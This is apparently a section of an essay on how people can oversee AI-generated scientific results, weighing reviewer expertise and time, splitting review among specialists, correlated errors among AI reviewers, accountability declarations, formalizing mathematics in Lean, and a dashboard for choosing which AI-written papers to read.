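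### Time, expertise and comprehension

Premise 3 was that many AI-produced results hold for reasons no individual human reviewer can grasp. The audits of the AI Scientist give it little support. A third-year undergraduate set up and ran the system for Beel and colleagues, and the faults they describe are not hard to understand. Luo and colleagues' reviewer mostly lacked the records, which developers can supply. A false result can't support the premise either, because there is no reason why it holds.

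Reviewers can run out of time. FARS wrote its 166 papers in about 17 days, and the review took 23 days and left 26 of them unreviewed. AI reviewers may reduce the backlog, since scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) judged GPT-5.2's reviews at least as good as the top-rated human's for 48.6 per cent of papers. But lack of time doesn't show that a reviewer couldn't check any particular paper. Reviewers could have read any one of the 26 in place of another paper. Time therefore supports premise 3 only if "can" means "can by the deadline", and then only for the results that nobody chose to read.

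More time may not help a reviewer who lacks the right expertise. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, but each problem came from a specialist who could solve it, so each has at least one suitable reviewer. A lack of expertise supports premise 3 only when a single result requires more specialities than any one person has, as might a study that combined a new statistical method, a simulation of blood flow and a trial in children. Several people could still understand such a study together, so it would be a problem for the individual requirement but not for the group requirement.

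An argument that no one could understand would support the strongest form of premise 3 and also defeat the group requirement. AlphaFold's unexplained predictions come close, but they don't include an argument. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that methods for making superhuman AI safe may rely on concepts people cannot follow, but they give no existing example. The hardest step of the Riemann proof may be the closest example so far, though mathematicians expect to understand it eventually. None of the audits describes an empirical result that the right specialists could not follow given enough time and complete records.

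## Dividing oversight among specialists

If no one person can check an AI-written study but a group of specialists could, somebody has to decide who reads which part. Suppose an AI system estimates how much damage a flood would do to a town. The study has ten parts, from rainfall records through a model of the river to the cost of repairs, and each part uses the output of the one before. A hydrologist can judge the river model and a builder can judge the repair costs, but neither can judge the other's part.

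In *distributed oversight*, different people are responsible for checking different parts or aspects of one result. Organisers can assign each specialist a part to check or one kind of error to look for, or they can ask a second team to repeat the work.

### By part, by kind of error, or by repetition

A specialist who checks a single part can do it in depth. A hydrologist may notice that the river model leaves out a dam upstream, which few other people would spot. This arrangement also takes the least work, because each part needs only one reader. However, errors are easier to miss where the parts connect, which is where the lake team could have gone wrong. For example, the river model may give the water's height above sea level when the next part requires its depth above the street.

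Mathematicians can avoid this problem because a proof checker also tests whether the parts of a proof fit together. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check a difficult proof. Johan Commelin led the project, and he and more than a dozen other contributors finished it in July 2022. Lean, the proof checker they used, would have rejected any part that used a theorem from another part in the wrong form.

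Such projects used to take years. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* lists four in mathematics that took human experts between a year and a half and 11 years. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports using AI to formalize a 145-page research paper in about 36 hours. People still have to read the formal statement, but they no longer have to write the proof. Empirical research has no comparable program to check whether the parts reviewed by different specialists fit together.

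When organisers divide the work by kind of error, a statistician, a programmer and a hydrologist each read the whole flood study. The programmer follows the water level through all the code and has a good chance of noticing that its meaning changes. The statistician may notice that two distant parts use the same ten years of data, one to build the model and the other to test it. This arrangement misses errors that take two kinds of knowledge to see. For example, the code may correctly apply a standard method that assumes floods occur independently, when floods on this river come in clusters. The programmer and the statistician see nothing wrong with the code or the method, and the hydrologist, who knows about the clusters, may not read the formula. Dividing the work this way also takes more time, since three people reading ten parts makes 30 readings instead of ten, although each can skim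 what doesn't concern them.

The community check of the Riemann proof divided the work this way, with people checking the statement and programs testing the steps. Heidari and Mohseni recommend a similar division for peer review. AI systems would openly check statistics, code and references, while a human reviewer whom the editor knows by name would evaluate the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation.

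A second team that repeats the study can find errors that nobody thought to look for. It has to build its own joins, so it is unlikely to confuse sea level with street level in the same place as the first team. If it finds half the damage, at least one of the studies is wrong, but as with the conflicting measurements of the W boson's mass, nobody yet knows which one or where the error is. Repetition misses errors that the teams share, such as those from faulty rainfall records, and agreement between the teams doesn't explain why the result holds. It also requires a whole second study. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI systems carry out replications, which would save a lot of expert time.

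### What the joins cost

A hypothetical example shows how much the joins between parts can matter. Suppose each of the ten parts has a 5 per cent chance of containing an error, and a specialist catches 90 per cent of errors. Each part then has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing an uncaught error, and the chance that at least one part does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 per cent.

A study with ten parts in a row has nine joins. If each join has a 2 per cent chance of error and nobody checks the joins, the chance that the study still contains an error is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ × 0.98⁹, or about 21 per cent. If reviewers check the joins too, again catching 90 per cent of the errors, the chance falls to about 6.6 per cent.

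| Who checks | Number of checks | Chance that an error survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50% |
| One specialist for each part | 10 | 21% |
| Two specialists for each part | 20 | 17% |
| One specialist for each part and one reviewer for each join | 19 | 6.6% |

Organisers who can add more checks reduce the risk far more with nine checks on the joins than with a second specialist for each of the ten parts. Even if the two specialists' mistakes are independent, as in the third row, the ten extra checks help little because most of the remaining risk comes from the joins. Checks on the joins may take longer, since the reviewer has to know something about both sides, and they may catch a smaller share of errors. But even a reviewer who caught only half of the errors in the joins would reduce the 21 per cent to 13.

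In a real study, the 90 per cent would be the hardest of these numbers to find out. Organisers could estimate it by planting errors, as LIGO planted a signal, but they would have to plant some where the parts connect as well as within the parts.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 1 per cent of errors. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is 0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5 per cent, and the second reviewer misses 55 per cent of the errors that the first misses.

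People can miss the same errors, for instance because they trained in the same laboratory, but there is much more direct evidence that AI systems do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models. Two accurate models may therefore be less useful as a check on each other than their separate scores suggest.

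*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The best model got 90.5 per cent right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote often discarded a correct answer.

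This is a good reason not to settle a scientific dispute by counting AI reviewers' votes. If one of 15 reviewers says the flood study confuses sea level with street level, an editor can have someone check the code, however the other 14 voted. But 15 reviewers may raise many objections, and a person has to check them.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. A common formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *n* is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For nine judges, a correlation of about 0.39 gives 2.2, and at that correlation a panel of any size would count as no more than 2.6 independent votes.

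*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with systems built specifically for making judgements and found that both were wrong in the same places, so using a different kind of AI system may not help. Organisers can't easily detect shared errors from the outside. Some methods estimate how often models err by assuming that they err independently, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that these methods fail when models share errors. A contradiction is more informative, since a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them.

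### How much reviewers overlap

The best evidence about scientific reviewing comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Three AI systems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had already published the human reviews. Forty-five scientists then judged 2,960 individual criticisms from these reviews for correctness, importance and supporting evidence.

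To measure overlap, the researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. There were too many pairs for people to compare, so the researchers used a language model, which had given the same labels as people on 93 per cent of a test set. Allowing for the model's errors, they estimated that 20.9 per cent of pairs from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with 3.4 per cent of pairs from two people and 5.1 per cent of pairs from a person and an AI.

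The sixfold difference between the first two figures exaggerates how alike the AI reviewers were, because the AI reviews were shorter. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, and the average was about four, compared with nearly nine in the human reviews. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share two, 2 of the 16 possible pairs of criticisms match, or 12.5 per cent, but if they make nine each and still share two, 2 of 81 pairs match, or about 2.5 per cent. The instruction to report only the most important problems probably also increased the overlap.

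A simulation of different panels, based on the 53 papers that had three reviews of each kind, is easier to interpret. A criticism counted as useful if it was correct, significant and well supported.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one reviewer | Useful and raised by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two people and one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
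| One person and two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

About 45 per cent of the criticisms from three human reviewers were each made by only one of them, compared with 24 per cent for three AI reviewers. The AIs therefore repeated one another more, though not six times as much. Replacing one person with an AI made almost no difference, but replacing all three eliminated more than half of the useful criticisms that only one reviewer would have made.

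The last two columns leave out any criticism that more than one reviewer made. If all three AIs had found the same fatal flaw, the authors would have heard about it, but these columns would not have counted it. The table is therefore a better measure of what an extra reviewer adds than of how good a panel is. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), which compared four AI agents with human reviewers of 72 data-analysis projects, similarly warns that overlap with human reviewers doesn't measure quality, because a criticism that only the AI makes may be an insight or a mistake.

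The researchers also did not plant errors in the papers, so they could not measure how often two reviewers miss the same one. Reviewers can agree about what they notice and still miss different errors. But the results above from law and from AI judges make it reasonable to expect that AI reviewers' misses are correlated too.

Only about 26 per cent of one human reviewer's criticisms had a match in another's review. If people reviewed independently and every problem were equally easy to notice, this would mean that each reviewer finds about 26 per cent of the problems, and that three reviewers together miss about 41 per cent. Those assumptions are crude, since some problems are obvious and some criticisms are a matter of taste, but with so little overlap, a fourth reviewer would probably still find many new problems.

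### Matching reviewers to errors

The scientists' comments also support dividing the work by kind of error. They praised the AI reviewers most often for their statistics and for reading the source code. In one quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the team had used. The scientist assessing this review was impressed and admitted that they do not regularly read code, because it takes too long.

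The most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know the norms of a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the settings needed to reproduce its analysis, but a physicist replied that collaborations at CERN keep these internally and aren't expected to publish them. The AI reviewers also overlooked details in long papers. Claude Opus 4.5 said that one team had not corrected a known bias in air-pollution models, although the paper described the correction in detail.

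For the flood study, a sensible panel might use an AI system to check the statistics and code, a hydrologist and a builder to judge whether the assumptions suit the river and the town, and at least one person to follow the numbers from each part of the analysis to the next. An independent team could then repeat only the calculation that affects the final figure most. These models are now well behind the best available, so the best division of work between AI and people will have changed and should be tested again.

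AI reviews take up expert time too. Depending on the system, 14 to 18 per cent of the AI criticisms were wrong, compared with 8 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. The scientists spent 469 hours judging the criticisms, in 109 assessments that averaged more than four hours each.

### Making someone answer for the result

Several recent proposals focus more on holding a person accountable for the result than on finding errors. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands, places responsibility for correctness "exclusively with the human authors", even if AI did much of the work. It asks authors to disclose the tools they used and suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission.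 The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

The Declaration establishes who is responsible when something goes wrong. This gives authors a reason to check their work, but not the ability to do so. Someone could accept responsibility for the whole flood study while understanding only two of its ten parts. The suggested requirements would do more, since a description of the central argument would show whether anybody understood it, and a formal proof would ensure that it was correct. But organisations don't have to adopt them, and the working group behind the Declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have little influence over AI companies.

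Heidari and Mohseni's named reviewer has a more specific job, which is to explain the central argument. In the flood study, that argument is how ten parts lead to one estimate of damage, so the reviewer would have to look at the joins between the parts. This proposal therefore comes closest to ensuring the checks that matter most in the worked example. However, one person may not know enough about all nine joins, in which case an editor would need to name several people and record which joins each had checked.

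### Keeping track of what people understand

Heidari and Mohseni's labels, *verified* and *understood*, come with four rules:

1. Authors who report an AI-found result state whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. Authors whose argument relies on a result that nobody understands disclose this.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining verified results, and institutions give credit for it.
4. This work starts with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect which questions people pursue.

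The first two rules don't produce understanding, but they stop people from assuming it exists. They are also easier to enforce than rules about how researchers use AI in private. A colleague can ask questions that expose a false claim of understanding, but can't tell whether the author read an AI system's interpretation before forming their own. The third and fourth rules could produce understanding if someone funds the work.

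The labels are less informative about correctness. A result can count as verified because Lean checked its proof or because an independent team repeated the experiment, and these checks differ greatly in strength. If the second team's AI system was a near copy of the first team's, its agreement might be very weak evidence. A journal should therefore state, beside the label, how the result was checked.

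The label "understood" can also hide a gap in understanding. As with the lake team, ten people could each explain one part of the flood study while none could explain how two of the parts fit together. A list of who can explain each part and each connection between parts would be more informative than a single label.

*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can find gaps, repair them, simplify the argument or certify that it seems correct. Trombetti wants separate credit for generating a proof, verifying it, and "humanization", which means turning it into something that people can learn from. Someone who turns a fifty-page proof into a clear five-page argument would get credit for their own mathematical contribution.

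Separate credit is a good idea because it gives people a reason to do work that authorship usually hides, and it records who checked what. It is less certain that a proof will be checked for correctness, since that depends on whether a competent person decides to read it. Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems in group theory without checking every detail, partly to see what readers find. If thousands of people do the same, most proofs may get no readers, and visitors could mistake a lack of complaints for approval. The site could still save effort by recording failed attempts, so that others don't pay for an AI system to repeat them.

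### How to formalize mathematics

Mathematicians disagree about whether to get everything checked as soon as possible. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, argues that AI is ready to build a formal library of all known mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, share the aim but think a bad formalization of existing results would be worse than none.

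Their reason is that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it, at least when the theorem was not in doubt. In February the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already formalizing. The team tried to clean up the AI-written code, decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and went back to writing its own with AI's help. Avigad and colleagues are more positive about the Navier-Stokes proof, where the Lean version removed doubts about a text they found mostly incomprehensible.

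*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) summarises the rest of the plan. People would manage the main libraries, review additions in public, avoid duplication and link each theorem to the existing literature. AI would do much of the writing. In the Tau Ceti project, AI systems also review one another's code. Avigad and colleagues think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, and they want a non-profit platform to keep mathematicians in control of the tools.

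Lean's kernel would ensure that the proofs are correct under either approach. The careful plan adds shared definitions, which make it safer to combine projects. If every project uses the same definition of a group, nobody has to check whether the word means the same thing in two projects. Public review also provides some accountability, but reviewers' time is scarce. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman describes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, who also co-wrote the plan, to put AI-written results in a separate library called "merely true". The library would require only that Lean has checked the results. This would protect Mathlib's reviewers but secure little beyond correctness.

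It is less clear that the careful plan would secure understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it. If an AI system does the formalizing, people lose that benefit unless they work through the code themselves. Farmer's *How to Build a Formal Mathematical Library in which Communication is Prioritized* proposes a library that need not have every detail checked by machine, so that it can concentrate on communicating ideas. This would give up some certainty for readability. That trade seems less justified now that AI can easily supply formal proofs, since a library could provide a readable explanation alongside a checked proof.

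### Choosing which studies to read

All of these proposals assume that someone has already decided a result is worth an expert's time. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* describes a dashboard for making that decision when an AI system produces more studies than people can read. Its designers, Rikathi Pal and Klaus Mueller, tested it on the first 103 papers from FARS. The dashboard groups papers by topic, shows which weaknesses reviewers mention most, and plots each paper's novelty against its review score. An overseer could notice, for example, that weak comparisons with earlier methods are common in low-scoring papers and ask the AI system's developers to fix the cause.

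The dashboard doesn't ensure that results are correct or that people understand them, and its designers say that it doesn't validate claims. It can only direct people to papers that need checking, and how well it does so depends on the scores. An AI reviewer gave about three quarters of the papers between 5 and 6 out of 10, while human volunteers gave an average of 3.17. The two sets of papers and the scoring guides differed, but the gap is large enough to doubt that the AI scores would lead an overseer to the worst papers.

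The measure of novelty is also weak. A paper scores highly if its keywords are rare among the other papers, so unusual keywords could make an ordinary study look original. Domain experts have not yet tested whether the dashboard helps them.

Overseers who use such a tool should spend some of their time on papers chosen at random. Suppose they can read 20 of every 100 papers, and they use the dashboard to select 15 and draw the other five at random from the rest. If a tenth of the papers it did not select contain a serious error, the five random papers have about a 41 per cent chance of including one of them. After ten such batches, the overseers would almost certainly have found an error that the dashboard had missed, and they would have a rough idea of how many more there were.
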